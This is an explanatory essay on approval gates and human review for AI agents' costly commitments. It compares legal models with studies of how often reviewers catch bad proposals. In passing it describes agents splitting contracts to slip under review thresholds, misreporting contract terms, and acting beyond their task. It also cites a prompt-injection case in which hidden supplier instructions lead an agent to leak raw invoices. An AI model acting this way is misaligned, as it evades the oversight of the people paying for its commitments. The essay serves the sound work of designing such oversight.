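An agent could buy the same capacity through eight contracts of $45,000 each, and every one would pass. It might do this without intending to evade review, because an agent instructed to avoid delays may find that small orders go through faster.

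Each of these contracts would fail the review test on its own, because a review would cost $1,300 and be worth $1,125. But if all eight rest on the same forecast of the company's needs, one mistake in the forecast would make them all bad, so a single review of the group is worth up to $9,000. This suggests that an aggregation rule, which counts linked commitments together, should group commitments that a single error would make bad. Contracts with the same supplier or for the same project will often qualify. Eight unrelated purchases usually won't, and grouping them would save little because the reviewer would have to examine each one.

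In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) argue that the rules for an agent's permissions should cover the whole sequence of steps, including its cumulative risk, as well as each step. This is because steps that are acceptable one at a time may be unacceptable together, such as drafting a payment and then approving it.

The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), an open standard for agents that buy and sell advertising, is a working example of aggregation. A buyer registers a plan with one authorised budget for all purchases made under it. After each purchase, the agent reports how much it has committed, and the remaining budget falls. This limits the combined spending of several agents only if they all draw on the same plan.

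Agents can also overspend if the system updates the count too late. If two agents both see $60,000 remaining and each signs a $50,000 contract before either reports it, they will overspend by $40,000. The system can prevent this by reserving the money when it approves a purchase. A vendor's guide to automated campaigns, *Governance and delegated control*, describes a 24-hour limit that works this way. Issuing a new version of the campaign doesn't reset the limit.

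The company needs a running total of the unavoidable payments its agents have committed it to. A 24-hour limit would do little to control long commitments, because an agent could sign one contract every other day. The running total would fall as the company makes payments and contracts end. A cumulative budget for irreversible acts is similar, except that the amount used never falls.

When a small contract pushes the total over the limit, the reviewer should look at all the contracts in that total. Otherwise the reviewer may spend an hour examining a $2,000 contract and never see the $50,000 of contracts that came before it.

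### Published rules compared

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its "delegation envelope". An action is inside the envelope if it fits the task, relies on permitted evidence, follows an allowed method and is within the agent's authority. Since an agent can't always be sure of these things, they also describe a version in which the probability that all four conditions hold must reach a minimum, which rises with the severity of the action. An agent might reformat a document with modest confidence but would need far more confidence to make a legal commitment.

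In their example, an agent that rebooks a business trip may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the new fare is at most $200 higher. Otherwise it has to ask for approval.

Armesto and Kolb leave open how quickly the required confidence should rise. The review test gives one possible answer. It requires at least 80% confidence when the possible loss is $13,000, 95% at $52,000 and 98.9% at $240,000. But the probability in Armesto and Kolb's framework mostly concerns whether an action is authorised, and an authorised contract can still be a bad one. The agent may be certain that company policy lets it sign for 36 months and still be wrong about how long the company will need the capacity. The framework is also untested, and both authors are executives at a company that develops related software.

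Roitman's simpler rule is that an agent should ask a human if its confidence is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost is above its spending limit. The rule is easy to apply and hard to evade, because a proposal must pass all three checks to go ahead without approval. But it also sends humans many proposals that aren't worth reviewing. Roitman counts purchases as irreversible, so under a literal reading Luna would have needed approval to buy each box of greeting cards for Andon Market.

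*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a system that first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a human. Companies would draw up the lists according to how reversible an action is and how much damage it could do. A kind of commitment that nobody thought of would wait for a person, whereas an ordinary threshold might let it through. The approval queue would be longer, at least until the company has written enough rules for routine purchases.

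Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* adds a middle tier in which the agent goes ahead but tells a person. This tier would suit the ten-year storage contract, because a manager who disliked it could cancel for $2,000. For the 36-month cloud contract, notification would come too late, as monitoring would.

*Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes an example of a spending threshold in advertising, taken from AdCP's documentation. An agent with a $50,000 campaign plan may move up to $5,000 between sellers and spend up to $20,000 in one transaction. When it proposes a $25,000 purchase of television advertising, the system holds the purchase for human approval, and a person approves it on condition that the seller reports every week.

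According to Rijo, AdCP also requires a person to review every decision under plans that involve housing, lending, employment or pharmaceuticals, whatever the amount. Anyone who wants to relax this requirement must record a reason and a recent approval. The requirement covers a gap in the review test, where *L* includes only the company's own losses. A discriminatory job advertisement might cost the company very little but seriously harm the people it excludes.

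The rules would treat the two cloud offers differently:

| Rule | 36 months at $10,000 | Month to month at $13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review test | Stops | Passes |
| Armesto and Kolb | Passes if the agent is sure enough that it is authorised | Same, with less certainty required |
| Roitman | Stops | Stops if every purchase counts as irreversible |
| Huang and Zhou | Stops unless a rule allows it | Passes if a rule allows it |
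| $20,000 limit per transaction | Stops only if the limit applies to the total price | Passes |

A spending limit is the easiest of these rules to check, but acts with no price, such as deleting data, need a separate rule.

### Who classifies the proposal

All of these rules depend on a correct description of the proposal, and the agent trying to make the commitment often writes that description. An agent might record the long contract as "cloud capacity, $10,000 a month" and leave out its length. Similarly, Luna may not have classed its stricter phone rules at Andon Market as a policy change that needed approval.

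If the system lets the 36-month contract through by mistake, the company saves the $1,300 cost of a review but loses the $6,000 that the review was worth, a net loss of $4,700. If the system stops the monthly contract by mistake, the company spends $1,300 on a review worth $325, a net loss of $975. When it is unclear which contract is being proposed, the system should therefore stop the proposal if there is more than about a 17% chance that it is the 36-month contract.

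Even this probably understates the danger of letting contracts through. An agent that overlooks the 36-month term will think it has found the same service for $3,000 a month less. This misreading makes the agent more likely to propose the contract and lets the contract past the gate, so the contracts that get through are likely to be worse than average.

The obvious remedy is to have something other than the agent classify its commitments. Roitman recommends that one agent produce the work and another, perhaps running on a different model, check it. AWS advises companies to write the classification into a policy that a separate gateway enforces before the agent can act. A gateway that receives only the agent's summary will repeat the agent's mistakes, so it needs the contract itself. AdCP requires the buying agent to submit the full purchase request and the seller to run its own check.

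A separate classifier can also indicate how uncertain its findings are. In AdCP, the system that checks a purchase can attach a confidence score to each problem it finds, for example 0.95 for a definite breach of policy and 0.6 for a possible one, with a reason for the uncertainty. A company could send the uncertain cases to a person, although the scores will help only if they are reasonably accurate.

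People should still set the limits, because an agent that could raise its own limit could avoid the need for approval whenever it chose. AdCP's documentation, as Rijo quotes it, calls the boundary "a human decision, not a technical default".

Managers will quickly complain if the gate stops proposals unnecessarily, but a company may not learn that a contract wrongly passed until the bills arrive. Armesto and Kolb propose tracking the share of unauthorised actions that went ahead and the share of cases that the agent referred unnecessarily. To estimate the first share, someone has to read a random sample of the contracts that passed. AdCP also has trial modes that show which purchases a threshold would have stopped, without delaying them, so a company can find some of these mistakes before it relies on the gate.

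## Who approves, and what existing law offers as a model

Someone has to decide on each proposal stopped at the gate. Lawmakers have long faced the same problem with company directors and guardians, who also arrange long contracts that other people pay for. Lawmakers usually leave the decision to the people who pay, or to a court if those people can't judge the contract themselves.

### The candidates

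The table compares five possible approvers for a contract such as the 36-month cloud offer.

| Approver | Knowledge | Independence | Time to decide | Accountability | People outside the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows the task, perhaps not the company's plans | Low | Minutes | Strong if the user pays | Rarely considered |
| Manager | Knows the budget and often the plans | Moderate | Hours or days | One named person | Considered if company policy requires it |
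| Committee or board | Broad, with little time for detail | Fairly high | Weeks | Shared | Sometimes considered |
| Regulator or court | Mostly what the company submits | High | Weeks or months | Answers to the law, doesn't bear the loss | Considered if the law requires it |
| Another AI system | The full contract, but only the plans it has been given | Depends on the model and its instructions | Seconds | None of its own | Considered if its instructions require it |

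The user is the person who gave the agent its task. Someone who asks an agent to find them a phone contract is usually the right person to approve it, because they will pay for it and know best what they want. In a company, though, the user may be an engineer who needs computing capacity by Monday and whose department won't pay the bill, which gives them good reason to approve almost anything that arrives on time.

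A manager who controls the budget is a better choice, and may know that the product line is about to close. But a manager who promised that the agent would save money may be reluctant to refuse its proposals. A committee reduces this problem and can combine what its members know about finance, computing and future products. However, each member may assume that someone else has read the contract.

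A regulator or court would know less about the company than any of its managers. The main reason to involve one is that a contract may harm people who have no say in it. Suppose a property company's AI agent proposes a five-year contract for software that ranks applicants for flats. If the software is cheap, the managers have little reason to refuse the contract, even if the software wrongly rejects many applicants.

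Another AI system could read every contract at any hour, and Anthropic tried a version of this in Project Vend by putting an AI "CEO" over the agent that ran the shop. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research by more than 100 contributors, describes a similar design from IBM. It runs auxiliary agents alongside the main one, so that people don't have to rely on the main agent's account of itself. In the cloud example, an auxiliary agent might notice that the summary leaves out the monthly offer. But the report also warns that when AI systems oversee other AI systems, people may struggle to verify the oversight. Two agents running on the same model may also make the same mistake.

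A program with fixed rules avoids some of these difficulties. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule engine that works like the separate gateway described in the previous section and can make an action conditional on a person's approval. The proposal comes from a company that develops such systems. A rule engine is better at applying the threshold than at making the decision, because it can reliably detect that a contract lasts 36 months but can't judge whether the company signing it will need the capacity for that long.

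### Larger commitments and slower reviewers

A more thorough reviewer usually costs more, so the best choice depends on how much a mistake could cost. The previous section put the cost of a manager's review at $1,300. Suppose a committee of five takes two weeks to decide. Its members' time costs $1,500, the delay $1,400 and occasional wrong refusals $300, for a total of $3,200.

If, as before, 5% of proposals are bad and the manager catches half of them, the manager's review is worth $6,000 with $240,000 at stake, or $4,700 after its cost. If the committee catches 80% of bad proposals, its review is worth $9,600, or $6,400 after its cost. The committee is the better choice for this contract as long as it catches more than about 66% of bad proposals.

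At these catch rates, the committee's extra accuracy is worth its cost only when the possible loss is above about $127,000. A company could therefore let the agent sign alone when the possible loss is below $52,000, require a manager's approval between $52,000 and $127,000, and require a committee's approval above that.

Using an AI reviewer for everything else is cheap per proposal, but it can lose money if the reviewer flags too many good proposals. Suppose it costs $5 per proposal and flags a fifth of the bad ones for the manager, who refuses half of those. On the monthly cloud plan, where the company can lose at most $13,000, this saves an average of $65 per proposal. The AI review and the manager's time on bad proposals cost an average of $18. Each good proposal that the AI flags costs another $1,300, so the arrangement loses money if it flags more than about 4% of good proposals.

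### Directors' contracts in the UK

UK company law requires prior approval for one kind of long-term commitment. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 188* (2006), a company may not guarantee a director's employment for more than two years unless its members (usually its shareholders) have approved it by resolution. If the person is a director of a holding company, the holding company's members must approve too.

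According to the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, the rule exists because shareholders can remove a director by a simple vote, but a long contract can make removal too expensive. The Act reduced the limit from five years to two, though shareholders may still approve a longer contract.

The two-year limit applies to the "guaranteed term", which is often much shorter than the contract. It covers the period in which the company can't end the employment by giving notice, plus any notice period that follows. An extension also counts if the director can choose it, but not if only the company can.

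| Director's contract | Guaranteed term | Members' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, with six months' notice at any time | 6 months | Not needed |
| 18 months fixed, then nine months' notice | 27 months | Needed |
| 12 months fixed, which the director may extend by 18 | 30 months | Needed |
| 12 months fixed, which the company may extend by 18 | 12 months | Not needed |

This test avoids the main weakness of a threshold based on length. Applied to agents, it would let through the ten-year storage contract from the previous section, because the company can leave with a month's notice, but would stop the 36-month cloud contract. Contracts that are easy to exit need no separate exemption, because the right to leave already shortens the guaranteed term.

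The test still doesn't take into account how much money is committed. A director on a very high salary can have a two-year guarantee without a vote, while a 25-month guarantee at a low salary needs one. This would matter more for agents, because directors' contracts are all of the same kind and an agent's can be for anything from tea to computing. A company that borrowed the rule could multiply the guaranteed term by the monthly payment. For the cloud contract, this gives the $360,000 the company can't avoid paying.

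Section 188 also has an aggregation rule, which stops a company from avoiding the limit by signing one short contract after another. The unexpired part of a director's old guarantee counts towards the new term, but only if more than six months of it remain when the company signs the new contract. For example, if a company replaces a two-year guarantee with an 18-month contract after one year, the remaining 12 months bring the total to 30 months, so the members have to approve the new contract.

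An agent could easily learn to renew contracts in those last six months. The rule also covers only successive contracts with the same person, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that bought capacity through eight separate contracts at once. For agents, it would also need to cover contracts that depend on the same forecast, as the previous section suggested.

The members see the proposed terms before they vote. If they vote at a meeting, the company must make a memorandum setting out the contract available at its registered office for at least 15 days beforehand, and at the meeting itself. If they vote by written resolution, the company must send the memorandum to every eligible member with the resolution or earlier. A reviewer of an agent's contract should have the same access to the terms. The 15-day period would be harder to copy, because in the cloud example it would cost about $1,500 in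 higher monthly charges and the offer might expire first.

A wholly owned subsidiary is exempt from needing its own members' approval, which makes sense because its only member is the parent company. A similar exemption would suit a group in which a manager at the parent company has already approved an agent's contract on behalf of the subsidiary.

If the company doesn't get its members' approval for the guarantee, the rest of the contract still stands. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 189* (2006), the guarantee is void to the extent that it breaks the rule, and the company can end the director's employment at any time with reasonable notice. This remedy directly addresses the exit cost. Whether an unapproved contract made by an AI agent binds its principal is a separate question.

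### Guardians in Germany

Under German law, a court can appoint a guardian for an adult who can't manage some of their own affairs. Section 1853 of the German Civil Code requires the guardian to get the court's approval for some long contracts, because the adult who bears the cost may be unable to judge them. *Merkblatt für den Betreuer* (2023), a German court's leaflet for guardians, lists tenancy and lease agreements meant to last more than four years. An English leaflet from Amtsgericht Blumenthal, a local court in Bremen, gives the same limit.

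The 36-month cloud contract would therefore need approval under the British limit but not under the German one. The two laws protect different people from different contracts, so the difference doesn't show that either limit is wrong. But it suggests that a company should check what its own contracts could cost before copying a number of years from either law.

German law considers the type of act as well as the length of the commitment. A guardian needs approval to sell land, turn down an inheritance, give up the tenancy of the person's own flat, or let out the person's former home for any length of time. Ending a tenancy takes one letter, but the person may never get the flat back. This list serves the same purpose as a separate rule for irreversible acts would at an agent's approval gate.

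Requiring approval to end a contract can keep someone bound by it. A German court, for example, held that a guardian's notice to end a contract had no effect without approval, so the person under guardianship still had to pay. If a company requires approval before its agent cancels anything, a slow reviewer may miss the cancellation deadline. It would be safer to let the agent cancel without approval unless the cancellation would be hard to undo.

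Under German law, a lease that a guardian signs without the necessary approval is ineffective at first, and the guardian has to ask the court to approve it afterwards. The British rule instead keeps the director's contract in force and cancels only the long guarantee. The German approach protects the person under guardianship more fully, but the other party may have to wait to find out whether there is a contract.

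Deinert's comparison of the old and new guardianship law shows that Germany has also removed some approvals. Until 2023, a guardian was supposed to get the court's approval before starting a new business in the person's name, closing an existing one, or putting money into an ordinary investment account. Now the guardian only has to notify the court. Less usual investments, such as shares in a fund, still need approval. Guardians can also accept payments of up to €3,000 without the court's approval.

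Notifying the court resembles the tier in Amazon Web Services' guidance where an agent goes ahead but tells a person. Opening a business is a surprising case for notice alone, because it may involve leases and employees that are hard to give up.

The law also makes it harder to go around the court. For most invested money, the guardian must arrange with the bank that withdrawals require the court's approval. The bank then enforces the limit even if the guardian ignores it. A company could similarly tell its cloud provider not to accept any contract longer than a year from the agent without a manager's signature. This check would work even if someone gave the agent the wrong credentials.

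When a German court reviews a sale, it weighs the benefits, drawbacks and risks for the person under guardianship, starting from that person's own wishes. It doesn't consider the interests of others, such as possible heirs. Moving a decision to a court therefore makes it more independent, but doesn't by itself protect people outside the contract. In the example of software that ranks tenants, the law would have to require the court to consider the applicants' interests.

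### Multi-year purchasing by the US government

US federal law on multi-year procurement is a closer model for an AI agent's purchases, because it concerns officials who buy goods and services with public money. Congress usually provides that money one year at a time, so a multi-year contract could commit funds that Congress has not yet granted. These contracts can generally cover at most five years of purchases, and the agency must first determine that its need is reasonably firm.

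If Congress doesn't provide money for a later year, the agency cancels the contract and pays the supplier a cancellation charge up to an agreed ceiling. When that ceiling is above a set amount, the agency must notify Congress and wait 30 days before awarding the contract. The law therefore limits length and exit cost separately, so a five-year contract with a low cancellation charge needs less scrutiny than one with a very high charge.

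The 30-day wait is a weaker control than approval. Congress doesn't have to agree to the contract, but it has time to object and can refuse to fund it. A company could let its agent sign after a fixed wait unless a manager objects, so that it doesn't lose contracts because nobody answered. This seems too risky for a contract that is hard to leave, since the agent could sign it while the manager was on holiday.

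### Where the comparison fails

The British rule exists partly because directors can benefit from the contracts their companies give them. LexisNexis' *Transactions with directors* lists four kinds of transaction that need members' approval because they are considered particularly open to abuse: long service contracts, large property deals, loans and payments for loss of office. An AI agent gains no salary from a cloud contract, and the manager who reviews the contract usually gains nothing either, so there is less need to ask shareholders.

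However, an agent can have a conflict of interest through its supplier. If the cloud provider also supplies the purchasing agent, it could design the agent to favour its own long contracts. The buyer should then choose a reviewer with no connection to the provider, and another AI system from the same provider would be a poor choice.

The number of proposals is a larger difference. A company appoints few directors, and a guardian rarely needs a five-year lease, so members and judges can examine each contract closely. An agent could propose more long contracts in an afternoon than a company's members consider in a year. Drafting another proposal takes the agent almost no effort, whereas a guardian has to prepare a lease and explain it to a court. A gate for agents therefore needs a higher threshold or a cheaper reviewer than these laws use.

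These laws can also tolerate delay because the contracts they cover are rarely urgent. A company can usually appoint a director on six months' notice while it arranges a vote on a longer guaranteed term. An agent waiting for approval of a long-term purchase can't always buy the same thing month to month in the meantime.

Finally, directors and guardians are people with legal duties. A guardian who signs a reckless lease may have to pay for the damage, and the court can appoint someone else, so approval is an extra check on someone who already has reason to be careful. An AI agent has no assets to pay damages with, and Bengio and colleagues say that methods for assigning responsibility when agents fail are still at an early stage. Until that changes, the reviewer of an agent's contract has to check more than a judge would check in a guardian's lease, including whether the agent compared the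 obvious alternatives.

### What AI rules and guidance ask for

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. According to Bengio and colleagues, it requires that people be able to intervene in or stop such a system, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

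These powers are useful when a system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. Like monitoring, they come too late once an agent has signed a contract.

Article 14 requires approval before action only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another physical feature. At least two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The article has no similar rule for contracts, sets no threshold based on how long a commitment lasts, and doesn't name a manager, board or authority that must approve an agent's commitments.

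The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Even then, the duties usually wouldn't cover an agent that only buys cloud capacity.

Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI comes closer to an approval gate. As Bengio and colleagues quote it, organisations should define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval", especially before sensitive actions. Its four triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries.

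Several of these triggers could apply to the 36-month cloud contract. It is expensive and the company can't end it early, though reviewers might disagree about whether a contract that ends after three years is irreversible. It would count as outlier behaviour only if the agent normally bought by the month. None of the triggers is based on duration, so a company that wants such a limit would have to add it as a user-defined boundary. The organisation also has to choose who approves.

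In Principle 10 of the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues observe that people can't approve every step of an agent's work. They therefore recommend that people make decisions at defined points, which should depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Approval beforehand is one option, along with live monitoring, reviewing actions in batches and AI-assisted oversight.

Under the principle, developers should build the means for an agent to pause and ask, and the organisation that deploys the agent should choose the forms of oversight. If the agent passes work to other agents, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep oversight consistent across the chain. Otherwise, a purchasing agent could avoid a gate by asking a second agent that doesn't have one to sign. But these roles don't determine who has the authority to commit the company for three years.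 Like the EU and Singapore rules, the principle doesn't set a threshold by duration or specify an approving body.

Current products mostly leave the decision to the person using the agent. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back to a person, who may change its details before it goes ahead. A manager could use this to cut a 36-month term to 12 months without starting again. In a company, the person using the agent may be an engineer who urgently needs what the contract provides, so the company would have to send long contracts to someone else for approval.

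Bengio and colleagues also recommend relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. This works well for tasks with quick results, such as answering customers' questions. For long contracts, a company should relax the gate only after enough of the agent's earlier contracts have run long enough for mistakes to appear.

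## How often reviewers catch a bad proposal

The calculations so far assume that a manager refuses half of the bad proposals that reach the gate. Measured catch rates for several kinds of reviewer range from zero to about 80%, and the best-known figure is near the bottom of that range.

### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, decides in the user's place.

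Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment behind the change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

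Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

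Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The testers had no project of their own to lose. They were reading commands, which are often cryptic and take a second to approve. A manager reviewing a $360,000 contract has more time and more reason to take it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on).

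Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the users or their work.

If a manager caught only 13.6% of bad contracts, then by the review test, reviewing the 36-month cloud contract would be worth 0.05 × 0.136 × $240,000 = $1,632, barely more than the $1,300 it costs. The loss at which review breaks even would rise from $52,000 to about $191,000. The review would be worth $2,040 at a catch rate of 17%, and only $600 at 5%. These catch rates are only illustrative, because nobody knows whether people read contracts as carelessly as they read commands.

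### Prompts, plans and rejection rates

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work.

A proposal to sign a long contract is more like a plan than a single command. Such proposals are rare, an ordinary reader can understand them, and the right answer depends on what the company wants. They can also carry more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares the ways agents ask for permission, puts plans among the most informative requests and single commands among the least.

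However, a rejection rate is not a catch rate. If *p* is the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses, then:

rejection rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The same rejection rate can result from very different catch rates. If 5% of commands are dangerous, users who reject 3% of prompts could be catching 60% of the dangerous commands and refusing no safe ones. They could also be catching 13.6% of the dangerous commands and refusing 2.4% of the safe ones, or catching no dangerous commands at all.

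The 39% rejection rate is just as ambiguous. If 5% of plans were bad, at least 34 of every 39 rejected plans would be good. Many users probably reject a plan because they want changes, and the agent submits a new version a minute later.

The contrast is still encouraging for rare, weighty decisions, since it suggests that people push back when they have something to read and an opinion about it. But how the gate presents a decision may matter as much as the decision's importance. For example, an agent buying from a supplier's website could show the manager only a single command to approve, clicking "Accept", or it could show a plan with the 36-month term, the forecast behind it and the monthly alternative.

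### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to each request as requests pile up, a pattern security researchers call approval fatigue. Some eventually stop reviewing altogether. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic bases its argument that users shift towards monitoring partly on this difference. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that both figures are low, since even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of turns. Manual approval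 was the default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only mean that people had found the settings.

By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of the incidents, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave them too little information, for example by naming a script without indicating what it would do. A company can prevent its managers from switching a gate off, but it can't easily make them read contracts before approving them.

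An approval gate only for long-term commitments would at least send reviewers fewer requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a search or sending an email) were irreversible, so a reviewer who saw only those calls would have much less to read.

But Anthropic judged each call in isolation and couldn't reconstruct the sequence it belonged to. An agent might compare prices, fill in a form and submit it, and the last call would look like any other form submission even if it committed the company for three years. An agent could also copy a company's records to a new supplier, redirect the staff and let the old subscription lapse, which would be expensive to undo even if each call were easy to reverse.

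The estimate has two other weaknesses. Claude classified the calls, and almost half of them were for software development. The 0.8% is therefore weak evidence of how often agents commit their principals to something long-term.

### Commitments built from several steps

Reviewers can miss a bad proposal when a gate shows them one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user wants an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

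Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 actions each, in tasks that included procurement. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. Participants refused 45% of these bad actions when they saw a short description of the action. Adding the exact details raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps raised it to 68%.

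A fourth group saw the same facts as the group with the log, plus a statement of their combined effect, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. This group refused 76%, and its typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 39. With only 20 people in each group, the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance. There was no improvement for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

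A purchasing gate could use the same design. If an agent proposes the last of eight $45,000 cloud contracts, the manager should see "this brings the total for this forecast to $360,000", with links to the other seven. The company's running total of its agents' commitments could supply the figure. Hossain and colleagues found that automated checking also needs a record of earlier steps. Their monitoring software caught 86% of multi-step violations, but only 20% when they removed that record.

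### Purchases and court cases

People may also be better at catching bad proposals when the decisions are everyday ones rather than about code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond its assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven.

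This is only roughly a catch rate for bad proposals. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight, and 88% of these participants approved it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea.

Another group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money and three other categories. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Most of their rules (114 of 140) were "ask", and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually.

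The comparison isn't fully randomized, partly because Yan added participants to the rule-writing group later. But it is still a warning for companies, because an approval gate is essentially an "ask" rule: it makes the manager look at a long contract without giving any grounds for refusing it. A company could write down grounds for refusal in advance, such as a rule that nobody signs a contract that runs longer than the product's confirmed budget.

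Serious consequences don't guarantee careful review either. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person being sued never responded. The court can then rule for the company claiming the debt only if the company's paperwork meets certain requirements. The court granted all 92 requests for such a ruling, including six with defects serious enough to require denial, such as a claim made too late.

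Court staff had about four minutes for each case, and the files averaged 55 pages. With only six defective cases, the court's true catch rate could still be as high as 39%, but even that would be poor for decisions that can cost someone part of their wages.

Worledge and colleagues then gave similar cases to 66 law students, who had training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The students refused eight of the 11 seriously defective cases (73%). A second group, with an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages, refused nine (82%). The assistant's other benefits are better established. Students who used it were more accurate across all the requirements and about a quarter faster.

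When reviewers caught a large share of bad proposals, they also refused many good ones. The table applies the results to the 36-month cloud contract under the same assumptions as before: 5% of proposals are bad, catching a bad one saves $240,000, and refusing a good contract outright costs $108,000.

| Reviewers | Bad proposals refused | Good proposals refused | Average saving per review | Average loss from wrong refusals |
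|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | $5,400 | $8,500 |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | $9,100 | $14,600 |
| Yan, every action approved individually | 59.6% | 5.9% | $7,200 | $6,100 |
| Law students alone | 73% | 18% | $8,800 | $18,500 |
| Law students with AI | 82% | 9% | $9,800 | $9,200 |

Only the reviewers in Yan's study would save enough to cover the remaining $1,000 for a manager's time and a week's delay, with about $100 left over. The better screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues would make the company worse off, because it adds $3,700 in savings but $6,100 in losses.

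The losses are so large because the table treats every refusal as final. Sending a doubtful contract back with a question is much cheaper. If the offer stays open, a mistake means a week's delay and a second review, which together cost about $1,000. Wrongly questioning 14.2% of good contracts would therefore cost an average of $135 per review.

Managers would probably refuse requests less often than these participants did. Half of the requests in one experiment were bad, and more than a third in the other, so participants soon had reason to be wary. A manager who sees one bad contract in 20 may be less wary.

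### Automation bias

People who rely on automated advice tend to accept it without checking, even when they could have found its errors themselves. Researchers call this automation bias. In one study, law students caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant got right.

A second human reviewer may not help if they rely on the first. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors have serious consequences, describes a case in which a lawyer filed a document citing court decisions that didn't exist. The trial court relied on those decisions in its order, which an appeal court later set aside.

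Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when an agent compromised by an attacker was misleading them.

Trust affects the catch rate partly through the time a reviewer spends. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a document contains an error that takes *k* minutes to find on average, the chance of having found it after *t* minutes is:

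1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)

If *k* is five minutes, a reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within five minutes and a 90% chance within 11.5. Each further 11.5 minutes cuts the share of missed errors to a tenth of what it was. A reviewer who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they really are will stop 11.5 minutes too early and miss ten times as many errors.

In Lijo's model, this mistake adds the equivalent of 33.5 minutes per document, including the time spent dealing with missed errors. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are adds only about seven minutes. Both figures assume that errors are common enough for even the trusting reviewer to do some checking.

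Lijo tested an AI reviewer on drafts containing nine figures each. When he told it that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People may react differently, but a company should be careful about telling managers that its agent is "99% accurate", especially if that rate comes mostly from small, routine orders.

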